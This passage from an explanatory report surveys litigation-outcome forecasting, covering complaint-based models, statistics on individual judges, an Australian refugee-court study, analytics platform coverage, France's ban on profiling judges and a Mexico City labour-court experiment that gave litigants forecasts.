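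That is plausible, but they acknowledge that part of the curve follows from how entropy works. A forecast with maximum entropy gives settlement a probability of one third, so if the model is well calibrated, about a third of those cases will settle. Nearly all the highly confident forecasts are of wins or losses. Since 45% of the test documents come from settled cases, the settlement rate must be higher in the middle of the curve to offset the low rates at both ends. A better test would be to measure only the uncertainty between winning and losing, and then check which cases settle.

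### Forecasts from complaints and briefs

Earlier researchers mostly worked with one kind of case and one kind of document, and several chose employment suits. Nielsen, Nelson and Lancaster (2010), in *Employment Discrimination Litigation in the Post Civil Rights United States*, followed federal discrimination suits from 1988 to 2003 and estimated at each stage whether a case would end there. Like Lera and colleagues, they started from filings instead of published opinions. Most of the suits were brought by individuals and ended in a small settlement, and the outcome was hard to predict at the start.

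*Using Text Analytics to Predict Litigation Outcomes* (Alexander, al Jadda and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to forecast lawsuits with software and reports preliminary results. The work began in 2018 as a one-semester project at Georgia State University for an Atlanta law firm that represents employees.

Some of the same researchers later studied briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to the judge. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) examined 444 federal employment cases in which one side had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. They tried to forecast the ruling from features of the briefs, including sentence length and the use of words like "clearly" and "obviously". Citations to precedent predicted the result best. This doesn't show that adding citations wins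 motions, because a lawyer with a strong case may simply have more precedents to cite. The forecast also comes late, since by the time both sides have briefed summary judgment, they have usually paid for most of the work short of a trial.

The complaint, which opens the lawsuit, is available much earlier. In 2021, McConnell and colleagues used complaints to forecast rulings on motions in state courts, mainly in injury and vehicle cases. Their best result was 64.4%, according to Alexander's survey, against 50.1% for a naive guess. A ruling on one motion is narrower than the outcome of a case, but it may be what a lawyer needs to know at that stage.

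In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) collected about 10,800 complaints from US class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people with the same grievance, and trained language models to predict whether the plaintiff would win or lose. Most of the researchers worked at Darrow, a legal technology company. A model given the plaintiff's facts and allegations was right about 63% of the time, and models given only the allegations were right 65% to 67% of the time. Always guessing "lose" would have been right for 51% of the full set.

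The labels make these results hard to interpret. Semo and colleagues counted every settlement as a win, and settlements made up 99% of the wins in their data. Most of the losses were unopposed dismissals. The model was therefore forecasting whether a class action would end in a recorded settlement or an unopposed dismissal, and some of those dismissals may follow a private payment. A settlement could be anything from full compensation to a small sum paid to end the case. The researchers also split the cases at random instead of testing on later ones, which makes the test less demanding than the one in 2026.

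Semo and colleagues gave 200 of the complaints to law students and to legal experts from the company. They were right 53% of the time, slightly better than chance, and 60% of the time when they felt confident of their answer. A model tested on the same complaints was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. The experts may have been answering a slightly different question. Someone asked "Will the plaintiff win?" is likely to think about the strength of the claim, while the answer key recorded whether the parties settled. For comparison, Semo and colleagues cite an Indian study in which five legal experts matched the Supreme Court's decisions 94% of the time, after reading the court's own summary of the facts and its reasoning.

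### Forecasting the sum

The studies described so far forecast who wins or how a case ends, but for most defendants the size of the payment matters at least as much. *Predicting Securities Fraud Settlements and Amounts* (McShane, Watson and colleagues, 2012) forecasts both whether a case will settle and for how much. It covers federal class actions by investors, where a judge must approve any settlement, so the sum becomes public.

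The predictors of whether a case settled included how the company's shares had performed during the period in dispute and how many types of security were involved. The predictors of the settlement amount were the company's market value and how newsworthy the case was. The researchers used a hierarchical model, which uses data from all groups of cases to improve the estimate for each group. If an appeals circuit has only a few cases, for example, the model pulls its estimate towards the average for all circuits.

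McShane and colleagues also found that some cases were much more variable than others. Two lawsuits could have the same expected settlement even though one carried a far greater risk of a very large payment. An insurer that records only the expected settlement would treat them alike.

Consultants are now adding text analysis to this kind of model. Howrey and Dong (2026), writing for the consultancy Analysis Group, used a database of hundreds of securities settlements and found that measures of tone and certainty in the complaint improved forecasts of the settlement amount. As with citations in briefs, a confident tone may be a sign of strong evidence, so writing more firmly wouldn't necessarily raise the settlement. If many plaintiffs' lawyers tried it, tone would probably predict amounts less well.

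### Work outside the United States

Comparable tests from other countries are rare, partly because judgments are easier for researchers to get than the documents that came before them. Semo and colleagues point to one exception, a 2021 Chinese study by Ma and colleagues of 70,500 disputes over private loans. Its model used the plaintiff's complaint and a record of the debate in court to forecast whether the court would grant the claim, grant part of it or reject it. Because the debate takes place only once the case is before the judge, the forecast comes too late for a lender who is deciding whether to sue.

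*LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, covers an earlier stage, when a person without legal training asks a language model for advice about a civil case. It records whether the model predicts that each of the person's claims will succeed, succeed in part or fail. This is closer to what a client wants to know than a single label for the whole case, because a lender may recover a loan but not the interest.

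Xie and colleagues collected roughly 19,000 British tribunal cases that had already been decided. According to a University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) summary, GPT-3.5 improved more when the researchers showed it example cases from the same area of law than when they chose examples at random. The closest earlier cases were also the strongest signal in the American data.

### What the court record leaves out

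Suppose a model gives a $100,000 claim a 20% chance of a plaintiff win, a 50% chance of settlement and a 30% chance of a plaintiff loss. If a winning plaintiff gets the full amount and a settlement costs $10,000, the defendant's expected payment is $25,000. If a settlement costs $60,000, the expected payment is $50,000. The defendant would then have to set aside twice as much money, although the forecast outcome is the same. Lera and colleagues have data on the sums plaintiffs asked for, but they don't forecast what defendants paid.

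The defendant also controls part of what the model forecasts. A 50% chance of settlement describes what parties in similar cases did, which is of limited help to a defendant deciding whether to make an offer, because she wants to know what will happen if she refuses to settle. Dividing the plaintiff's 20% overall chance of winning by the 50% of cases that don't settle gives the plaintiff a 40% chance of winning if the case doesn't settle. But that figure comes from parties who did refuse to settle, and their cases may have been stronger or weaker than hers.

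A litigant has useful information that the court record doesn't include, such as the offers already exchanged, the documents that neither side has filed, and her lawyer's view of how a key witness will come across. Lera and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower limit on how predictable lawsuits are. Someone with both the record and this private information should be able to predict the outcome better, though nobody has measured by how much.

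Disputes that never become lawsuits are missing from all of these datasets. Some people accept a payment before suing, and others give up or never learn that they have a claim. For a company estimating the cost of dismissing 100 employees, this gap may matter more than the accuracy of any forecast. If each lawsuit costs an average of €18,000, the total is €180,000 if ten employees sue and €450,000 if twenty-five do. The company's own personnel records are a better source than court records for estimating how many will sue.

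## Statistics on individual judges and the products that sell them

Lawyers who know which judge will hear a case want to see that judge's record, and litigation analytics companies sell it as a percentage. In the US civil lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied, adding judges' records to a forecast that already used the rest of the court file improved it little. In other kinds of case, judges' decisions differ far more than chance can explain. The value of the percentage depends mostly on how many decisions it covers and how those cases came to the judge.

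### When a gap between two judges means something

If one judge grants 70% of requests and another grants 50%, the first may be more generous or may have heard stronger requests. Over many cases, random assignment removes the second explanation, because both judges then receive about the same proportions of strong and weak requests. Without random assignment, the rates are hard to interpret. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes an asylum study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that compared three judges who granted most claims with three who granted few or none. Vulnerable claimants, such as minors, went disproportionately to the strict judges. The raw gap therefore understates how differently the judges decide if these claimants had stronger claims than average, and overstates it if they had weaker ones.

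Random assignment is no help when there are few decisions. Suppose a judge has granted 14 of 20 requests. The true rate, meaning the share the judge would grant over a very long run of similar requests, could be well above or below 70%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share granted, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

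| Requests granted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 67% to 73% |

With only 20 requests, the data can't rule out a judge who grants half.

When a product ranks many judges on a few decisions each, chance alone can make identical judges look different. If 100 judges would each grant half of their requests in the long run, each has a 5.8% chance of granting 14 or more of the first 20. About six judges would therefore appear generous, with grant rates of 70% or more, and about six others would appear strict, with rates of 30% or less. Over their next 20 requests, the judges in both groups would grant about ten on average.

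A careful vendor can correct for this by pulling each judge's rate towards the court's average, as McShane and colleagues did for appeals circuits with few securities cases. In a simple version, the vendor adds 20 imaginary requests to each judge's record, decided at the court's average rate. The rate for the judge with 14 out of 20 then becomes (14 + 10) / (20 + 20), or 60%. The more the judges really differ, the fewer imaginary requests the vendor should add.

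### Thirty Australian judges

Some differences between judges remain after these tests. Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and Walsh (2022), in *A Data Driven Approach to Evaluating and Improving Judicial Decision-Making*, used a computer program to analyse 6,756 judgments from Australia's Federal Circuit and Family Court. A tribunal had refused the applicants protection as refugees, and they asked the court to set that decision aside for a serious legal error. Of these applicants, 519 (7.7%) succeeded. Among the 30 judges with at least 50 decisions, the success rate ranged from 0.6% to 23.1%. The table adds Wilson intervals for five of these judges.

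| Judge | Applications | Successful | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 65 | 15 | 23.1% | 14.5% to 34.6% |
| Riley | 161 | 35 | 21.7% | 16.1% to 28.7% |
| Driver | 792 | 90 | 11.4% | 9.3% to 13.8% |
| Street | 1,144 | 23 | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| Vasta | 165 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.4% |

Chance can't produce gaps this large. At the average rate, about 88 of Judge Street's applicants would have succeeded.

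Location explains part of the variation, since applicants won 13.4% of cases in Melbourne and 6.2% in Sydney. But judges in the same city also differed. In Sydney, Judge Barnes found for 30 of 222 applicants and Judge Emmett for 5 of 391.

Legal representation matters even more. Applicants with a lawyer won 15.6% of the time and those without one 2.4%. About 41% of Judge Street's applicants had lawyers, close to the average for all the judges. If his applicants had succeeded at the overall rates for people with and without lawyers, about 87 would have won, so representation explains almost none of his applicants' low success rate.

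Case assignment is harder to assess. The court says it assigns cases at random among the judges on a specialist panel, but quicker judges receive more cases, and senior judges keep some discretion.

The database also leaves out cases in which the government conceded, because it contains only published written judgments. In 2017–18, 62 of 88 successful challenges to decisions of one tribunal, the Immigration Assessment Authority, ended by consent. If government lawyers concede more readily before judges who often find for applicants, those judges' records are missing more of the strongest cases, and the real difference between judges is larger than the published one.

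Oral rulings could have the opposite effect. Judge Street gave 1,000 of his 1,144 judgments on the day of the hearing. When a judge rules orally, the case is missing from the data unless someone asked for a written version, and a losing applicant who plans to appeal has a strong reason to ask. The data may therefore overstate the refusal rates of judges who rule orally.

A single success rate per judge can also hide differences that matter to litigants, such as how applicants with and without lawyers fare. Judges Driver and Smith have similar overall rates, 11.4% and 11.7%, but applicants with lawyers won 30% of the time before Judge Driver and 19% before Judge Smith. Without a lawyer, 3 of 469 applicants (0.6%) won before Judge Driver, compared with 7 of 158 (4.4%) before Judge Smith.

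### The dispute over Judge Street

In 2015, years before this study, Judge Street rejected an application, and the applicant appealed, alleging bias. *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics* (Cesta, 2024) reports that the evidence included a sworn statement that the judge had rejected 252 of 254 applications. The appeal failed. According to *Data and Judicial Impartiality* (Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and colleagues, 2022), the appeal judges held that raw statistics mean little without an analysis of the individual decisions. They added that even a series of wrong decisions might not prove bias, because it could come from "human frailty on the part of the judge".

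Four years later, a group at Macquarie University counted 830 rejections in 844 migration cases decided by Judge Street. Higher courts had overturned 91 of his decisions. The 91 reversals are better evidence of a problem than the rejection rate, because in each case another court had examined the decision and found it wrong. They would be more informative if compared with the same figure for his colleagues. His court responded that he was receiving mentoring.

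The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia objected again when the study of 30 judges came out. Its *Statement to Damien Carrick, ABC Law Report* (2022) called the method a "limited and simplistic approach" that could mislead litigants, because it relied on details from the cover sheets of judgments and ignored the judges' reasons.

The court is right that a cover sheet can't show whether a decision was correct. Ghezelbash and his co-authors agree that their figures don't establish causes, although they suspect that unconscious bias explains some of the variation. But correctness hardly matters for a forecast, because an applicant whose case goes to Judge Street has a poor chance even if all the judge's refusals were sound. The figures can therefore be useful to a lawyer advising a client, even if they are weak evidence for an accusation against the judge.

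Two Australian legal scholars, Gabrielle Appleby and Brian Opeskin, made a related objection in 2020, in reply to Gavin Silbert's statistical critique of a different court, the Victorian Court of Appeal. They warned that quantitative work without a rigorous method can mislead the public and damage confidence in the courts. They asked that such work collect data carefully and explain its methods transparently. The 30-judge study goes a long way towards meeting that standard, but it does not solve the problem of the missing cases.

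### Can a model learn one judge's habits?

A success rate treats all of a judge's cases alike. A more ambitious approach models how the judge responds to the facts. Zambrano tried this with 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't rank them, so judges have plenty of room to differ.

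A language model extracted the facts from each judgment, including what each parent had asked for, the child's wishes, any history of abuse, and the parents' housing. Standard algorithms then used these facts to predict whether the child would live with the mother, with the father or with each in turn. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 presiding judges, and a general model on 11,975 rulings from other judges' cases.

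Zambrano's best single-judge model had an average F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model, but the two were tested on different cases. The single-judge model was tested on 63 rulings by one judge and predicted 60 correctly. After Zambrano changed the balance of outcomes in the training data, it predicted 57 correctly, and this difference of three rulings lowered its score by about six points, to 86.54%.

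Testing both kinds of model on the same judge's rulings is fairer. The single-judge model beat the general model for all 13 judges with one algorithm, and for nine with each of the other two. The average lead was between three and six points, depending on the algorithm.

This supports a judge effect, but the study's design allows other explanations. Most of the judges worked in a single court, so their models could also have learned local conditions. A model trained on the judge's colleagues in the same court would be a better comparison. The 18,937 rulings also cover only 10,306 cases, because each child gets a separate ruling, and siblings often get the same result. If one sibling's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test data, the single-judge model had in effect been trained on the answer, while the general model had not.

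Some results don't fit the idea of a personal signature. For a judge in Réunion, a model trained on that judge's own rulings scored 85% with one algorithm, while a model trained on a judge in Besançon scored 92% on the same 72 rulings. This is most likely because scores on so few rulings vary a great deal. The study also took its facts from finished judgments, so it classifies past rulings instead of forecasting new ones.

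Zambrano also cites an experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling in which a model correctly predicted 65% of Strasbourg outcomes from the judges' surnames alone. The surnames also show which country the applicant is complaining about, because the judge elected for that state normally sits on the case. The model's accuracy may therefore partly reflect differences between countries rather than between judges.

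A judge effect of a few points in French custody cases is compatible with the American finding that judges' records add little to predictions. Custody law gives judges wide discretion, and a judge decides every case in the French data. Many American civil suits end in a settlement or a default judgment, where the judge's preferences have less influence.

### Seven platforms, one question

Even a sound method gives wrong results if the software miscounts the cases. In 2019, 27 librarians from universities and law firms tested seven American platforms with 16 questions of the kind lawyers ask, and updated the work in 2020. One question was how many patent cases the law firm Irell & Manella had litigated before Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware since January 2007. The ABA Journal's *Not all litigation analytics products are created equal* gives the answers from six of the platforms.

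| Platform | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | 0 |
| Monitor Suite | 5 |
| Docket Alarm | 6 |
| Westlaw Edge | 0, 3 or 11, depending on how the user searched |
| Lex Machina | 13 |
| Docket Navigator | 14 |

All the platforms draw on PACER, the federal courts' online records system, which charges for access. Michael Sander, the founder of Docket Alarm, estimates that buying every record would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, so each company buys what it can afford. Two of the seven also covered only certain types of case. A vendor may identify these cases by a code that the plaintiff's lawyer chooses from a list of more than 90 when filing the suit. The lawyer can pick only one code, so a suit with both a contract claim and a patent claim may be missing from a patent database.

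The ABA Journal cites research by Christina Boyd and David Hoffman, who found that these codes describe intellectual property and employment discrimination suits well, but not contract, property or injury suits. The Delaware question was about patents, where the codes work, so counts for contract disputes could be further apart.

Misspelt names of lawyers and firms in the court records also cause errors. When a lawyer changes firms, a platform may credit the lawyer's old cases to the new firm. Some products miss lawyers from other states who have permission to appear in a single case.

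A few missing cases can change the advice a client gets. Suppose a platform shows that the opposing lawyer has asked a judge to dismiss four cases and won every time. If the platform has missed two requests that the lawyer lost, the actual record is four out of six, or 67%. With so few cases, that record is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from 30% to 90%.

According to the legal technology site LawNext, only three of the seven platforms gave figures on damages, which an insurer needs to set a reserve. The librarians did not name a best platform and recommended checking the results against other sources, including the court's own list of filings. Their findings describe the products of 2019 and 2020, which the vendors have since changed.

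Coverage is a problem in France too. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025) counts about 1.3 million decisions in the public database, but decisions of the employment tribunals, where dismissed employees first sue, had not yet been added. A product built on that database alone would give the French company lawyer a win rate for appeals, but the employee's claim is probably at first instance.

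### What an accuracy figure can hide

A vendor that advertises "95% accuracy" may mean that its software extracts the results of past cases correctly or that its forecasts are correct. Software can extract results very accurately and still forecast poorly.

Researchers can check the first kind of accuracy by hand. Ghezelbash and colleagues had people compare the data for a random 5% of their cases with the original judgments. In the first check, 95% of the data were correct, but the program couldn't read most of Judge Emmett's judgments because their layout was different. Without the check, the effect of this layout could have been mistaken for a pattern in the judge's decisions. After the researchers corrected the program, a second check found that 99.91% of the data were correct. A commercial vendor could publish the results of the same test, with the error rate for each judge.

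A buyer of forecasts needs to know the base rate, the calibration, and whether the vendor tested the product on documents written before the decision. Some researchers have reported 98.6% accuracy for the Cour de cassation, but Zambrano points out that the court's drafting style reveals the result. The court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower court's ruling. A program can therefore score very well just by detecting the words "selon le moyen".

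### The French ban on profiling judges

In France, a company can sell statistics on courts but not on named judges. Article 33 of the law of 23 March 2019 bans reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

The ban was partly a response to SupraLegem, a project by Michaël Benesty that published statistics on how named judges decided refugee cases. Judges complained that such figures would push them towards the average and so interfere with their independence. The government also worried that litigants would use the figures to pick a favourable court. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, written under the name pommedeterresautee, Benesty recalls that an official inquiry named profiling and scoring as the main danger.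 The inquiry also cited his testimony that judges' names added nothing to his kind of analysis.

The ban covers more than commercial rankings. As Cesta reads it, researchers can't study whether male and female judges decide differently, because that would require using the judges' names. Statistics on whole courts remain legal, although the figure for a small court may in practice describe one judge. Zambrano replaced each judge's name with a random French word and kept the real names separate from the outcomes. On Cesta's broad reading, it is debatable whether this complies with the ban, since the software still had to use the names to group the rulings by judge.

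Cesta finds that scholars overwhelmingly oppose copying the ban elsewhere. The evidence for the harms it is meant to prevent is thin. He knows of no study that measures whether published statistics push judges to conform, and in a survey of 142 Australian judges about threats to their independence, nobody mentioned analytics. Where courts assign cases at random, litigants also have less opportunity to choose their judge. Experienced lawyers still know how local judges tend to rule, so a company that often appears in the same court can learn this despite the ban, while a first-time litigant can't look it up.

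Since 2025, the debate has moved from how people use judges' names to whether the public database should show them. Until now, judges have had to request the removal of their names and show a risk to safety or privacy. In May 2025, the judges' union USM (2025) called for the removal of all judges' and clerks' names, as in Luxembourg. The following month, UNSA-SJ and USM (2025), on behalf of court staff and judges, raised the matter in a joint letter to the justice minister.

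The ministry's working group agreed almost unanimously in July 2025 that judges' names should be removed, citing insults and threats against judges on social media. It wanted to remove lawyers' names too, because the national bar council insisted that lawyers and judges get the same treatment. That would also have made it much harder to calculate lawyers' win rates from public data. Publishers, technology companies and researchers could have obtained fuller versions of the decisions under a paid licence, but the ban on profiling judges would have stayed.

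A criminal justice bill later included an article that would have removed the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks. In June 2026, deputies in the National Assembly adopted amendments to delete the article. Houlié argued in *Amendement N°6* (2026) that removing the names would make decisions harder to understand. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues added in *Amendement N° 26* (2026) that wealthy private companies could rebuild the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers could not. The librarians' test supports their concern about cost, since even established American companies can't afford all the federal records.

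### Other countries

No other government that Cesta discusses has copied France's ban, and companies sell statistics on judges openly in the United States and Canada. He cites two Canadian scholars, McGill and Salyzyn, who doubt that a similar ban would survive Canada's constitutional protection of free expression. They prefer a voluntary quality mark, which experts would award to products that meet agreed standards. Vendors with poor products could choose not to apply, but buyers would still see that the mark was missing.

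Australia has no specific ban either, although using such figures to denigrate a court could in theory be contempt. Stewart and Stuhmcke, in *Judicial analytics and Australian courts*, call for professional guidelines on producing and publishing forecasts of judges' behaviour. The Australian Law Reform Commission has recommended that the federal courts develop a policy on statistical analysis of their own decisions. Its president, Justice Derrington, suggested that a statistic showing, for example, that a judge had never found for a refugee could prompt the head of the court to check which cases the judge had received and how the appeals had gone. A court is well placed to answer both questions because it has assignment records and unpublished cases that outside researchers lack.

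## Experiments that give litigants a forecast

A forecast can change how a dispute ends only if the people involved believe it and act on it. Accuracy tests can't show whether they do, so researchers have to give a forecast to some litigants, withhold it from others and compare the results. It also helps to know what litigants expect without a forecast, since those whose expectations are already realistic have little to correct.

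### What people expect without a tool

*Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) describes a mock negotiation in which 160 students received the same file about an injured motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Each student negotiated for the plaintiff or the defendant, chosen at random. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge would award, with a small reward for accuracy, and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair.

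In *The New Settlement Tools* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018), students playing the plaintiff predicted an average award of $38,953, and those playing the defendant predicted $24,426. The settlements they considered fair were even further apart, averaging $37,028 for plaintiffs and $19,318 for defendants.

Both sides had read the same facts, so private information can't explain the gap. Sides were assigned at random, so the gap can't come from people choosing the side they already believed in, as practising lawyers may do. The remaining explanation is self-serving bias, the tendency to read evidence in one's own favour. Under the settlement formula, two people with these average predictions have no settlement range unless a trial would cost them more than about $14,500 combined. The bias also appeared in a later laboratory replication, *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*.

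In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers about a case that they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance of achieving it. The median estimate was 70%, but once the cases had ended, by trial or settlement, 56% of the lawyers had reached their goal. Lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fall short didn't improve their calibration either.

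*Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, from UCI News, reports that lawyers who put their chances at 86% to 100% succeeded 70% of the time. It also reports that lawyers above 65% confidence were less likely to reach their goals than less confident colleagues, but this is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure, since the average success rate was 56%. More probably, the confident lawyers fell further short of their own estimates. If so, a lawyer's confidence carries some information, but a client who hears "90%" should assume a chance closer to 70%.

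Chao and colleagues also cite a study of failed settlement talks by Kiser, Asher and McShane. In 61% of the cases, the plaintiff went to trial and won no more than the defendant's last offer. Defendants made the corresponding mistake in 24%. These figures are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they seem. Suppose a plaintiff has a 39% chance of winning €100,000 and a trial would cost her €15,000. Although she will lose 61% of the time, she is right to refuse an offer of €20,000, because a trial is worth €24,000 to her on average.

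### The Mexico City labour court

The main test with real litigants took place in Mexico City's labour court, the largest in the country. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave forecasts to randomly chosen litigants and followed their cases for years. They reported the results in *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2018), and the peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024.

Mexico has no unemployment insurance, so dismissed workers depend on severance pay from their employers, normally at least 90 days' wages. The court received more than 35,000 claims a year, nearly all from dismissed workers, and finished fewer than 30,000. Private lawyers typically charged about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a claim and took 30% of what the worker recovered. Public lawyers were free but handled only about one case in ten. Most of the workers had never been to court, and 38% had found their lawyer on the pavement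 outside the building.

Both sides expected to do better than the court's record suggested. In the first phase of the study, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average and the employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%, a total of 147% even though only one side can win. The researchers' model put the workers' chance at 41%. Only 27% of the workers knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay, and many couldn't say correctly what their own lawsuit asked for. In closed cases, workers had collected on average a fifth of what they claimed and half of the legal minimum.

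### What the litigants received

Sadka and colleagues built the first forecasts from 2,158 closed cases in one of the court's 20 sections, each of which handles certain industries. For the later phases they used 5,005 cases from five sections. They based the predictions only on what a worker states when filing a claim, such as wage, hours, length of service, industry and the payments demanded. They tried several methods, from ordinary regression to random forests, fitting them on 70% of the cases. For each outcome they chose the method whose predictions correlated best with the results in the other 30%. A good correlation doesn't guarantee calibration, since forecasts that are all double the actual results still correlate perfectly with them.

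A sample sheet from the first phase puts the worker's legal minimum, if the judge rules in his favour, at 44,110 pesos. It then gives the results of similar cases:

| Ending | Chance | Average payment (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 65% | 26,052 |
| Judgment that the employer pays | 3% | 50,925 |
| Any other ending | 31% | 0 |

Multiplying each chance by its payment gives an expected 18,699 pesos, which the sheet prints in red. The same figures imply that workers who didn't settle collected only about 5,000 pesos on average. Because of the selection effect, this average isn't quite what this worker would get by refusing to settle.

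The sheet also overstates how often cases settle, because the data left out cases that were still open when the researchers built the model. These were about 29% of the cases filed in 2011 and 2012, and few cases that old ever settle. With them included, the settlement rate was about 55%. The research staff warned the litigants about this weakness and explained that the figures were averages.

The trial had three phases.

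| Phase | Who took part | Unit of randomisation | Cases | Who received the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March–May 2016) | Parties at hearings at any stage, one section | Case | 636 | Everyone present |
| 2 (October 2016–February 2017) | Parties at first hearings, five sections | Day | 1,096 | Everyone present |
| 3 (May 2017–August 2018) | Dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer | Day | 1,929 | The worker |

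A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining each sheet, without giving legal advice. In the first phase, the staff also asked the parties whether they wanted to delay the hearing and negotiate through a conciliator, a court employee who helps parties settle. In the first two phases, workers attended only 18% of the hearings and employers almost none, so the forecast usually went to two lawyers.

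### Who settled

In the first phase, about 6% of cases without a forecast settled on the day of the hearing, compared with 11% of those with one, or about five more settlements per 100 hearings. Sadka and colleagues describe this increase as 75% in one place and as a doubling in another. In the second phase, 16.5% of cases without a forecast settled on the day of the hearing. The rate was about four percentage points higher with a forecast, but that difference could be due to chance.

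Nearly all of the effect came from hearings that the worker attended. The table combines the first two phases and gives the changes in percentage points.

| Cases | Settled the same day without a forecast | Change with a forecast | Settled within 42 months without a forecast | Change with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker absent | 11% | +2 | 44% | −2 |
| Worker present | 23% | +15 | 50% | +9 |
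| Worker present, with a private lawyer | 23% | +21 | 45% | +15 |

The forecast had no detectable effect among workers with public lawyers. But only 132 cases involved these workers, even counting those in which the worker was absent, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

The researchers randomised the forecast but not attendance, and workers may have been more likely to attend when a settlement was close. Two checks make this explanation less likely. Among cases without a forecast, those the worker attended settled more often on the day, but 42 months later the gap had shrunk to about five percentage points, which could be due to chance. The court also assigned hearing times at random, and workers attended the earliest and latest hearings more often. When the researchers used these times to correct for the choice to attend, the estimate barely changed.

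Sadka and colleagues conclude that the forecast produced settlements that would not otherwise have happened, and did not just speed up those that would have. The evidence for this is weaker than for the same-day effect. After 42 months, the difference for workers who attended was nine points. If the forecast had no lasting effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. For workers with private lawyers, the difference was 15 points, and the corresponding figure is about one in fourteen.

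The lasting effect on the court as a whole is harder to find. A gain of nine points in 18% of cases and a loss of two points in the rest roughly cancel out. In a simple count, 48% of the forecast cases had settled by 2020, compared with 41% of the others. But 71% of the forecast cases came from the second phase, compared with only about half of the others. Cases in that phase were at their first hearing, so they probably had a better chance of settling anyway.

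### Whether the numbers mattered

Being approached by friendly staff might have been enough to make people think about settling. To test this, the researchers gave some litigants a leaflet that described the court's conciliators and urged settlement but contained no figures about their case, and found that it had no effect.

In the first phase, the researchers also asked a separate group to meet a conciliator before the hearing, without a forecast. They report in a VoxDev summary that this raised same-day settlement to 11%, the same rate as with the forecast. A court may therefore be able to increase settlements with a short meeting and no statistics. Sadka and Molina (2025), in *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico*, report smaller effects for the same research, 25% for the conciliator and 33% to 50% for the forecast.

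The forecast changed beliefs only a little. In the third phase, workers initially put their chance of winning at 89% on average. After a few minutes with the sheet, that average fell by six percentage points, and about 30% of workers lowered their estimate. The parties also didn't simply settle for the predicted amount. Only 29% of settlements reached with a forecast were within a quarter of that amount, compared with 24% of those reached without one. The sheet may have worked partly because workers learned from it how long a lawsuit takes or how often one ends with no payment, but the trial didn't test the sheet's parts separately.

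### Telling workers before they hire a lawyer

In the third phase, staff gave the forecast to workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet sued. Without the forecast, 39% settled with their employer within two months, and receiving it raised that share by about six points. The increase was smaller than the 15 points among workers who attended hearings, but the forecast reached everyone in the group instead of only the minority who came to a hearing.

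Sadka and Molina describe a further experiment in which workers received the forecast and an invitation for them to pass on to their employer, asking the employer to a conciliation meeting. About 51% of the workers came to the meeting with their employer, and 70% of those settled the same day, or 36% of all workers invited. It is unclear how many of these settlements the invitation caused, since many workers settle without one.

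### Money and hardship

More settlements help a court with a backlog, but a worker with a strong claim could lose by settling for too little. Sadka and colleagues therefore calculated what each worker in the first two phases was awarded, minus the private lawyer's fees. They discounted later payments by 50% a year, the rate implied by the median worker's survey answers.

The average award in pesos hardly changed. But workers who had received the forecast in person did clearly better on a second scale the researchers used, which works much like a logarithm and counts a gain at the bottom for more than an equal gain at the top. Fewer of these workers ended with nothing, and fewer won very large awards. If one worker gets 10,000 pesos instead of nothing and another gets 30,000 instead of 40,000, the average stays the same, but the first worker's gain probably matters more than the second's loss.

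The calculation counts every judgment at the full amount awarded. In the 17 cases where workers won a judgment and collected something, they received on average 52% of the award. Settlements are nearly always paid, so the comparison probably understates what workers gained by settling.

The evidence for the third phase comes from a telephone survey two months later. Workers who had received the forecast were seven percentage points less likely to have stopped paying for a basic service such as electricity, water or rent, and about seven points less likely to have lacked money for food on at least one day. They reported being slightly happier, but the difference could be due to chance, and they were no more likely to have found a job.

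### Why the lawyers may have kept quiet

When only the lawyers were at the hearing, settlement rates barely changed, even years later. Sadka and colleagues infer that the workers' lawyers didn't pass the forecast on. They explain this as an agency problem, in which someone acting for another person has different interests. Even a lawyer who takes 30% of the proceeds, and so seems to share the client's interests, can disagree with the client about when to settle.

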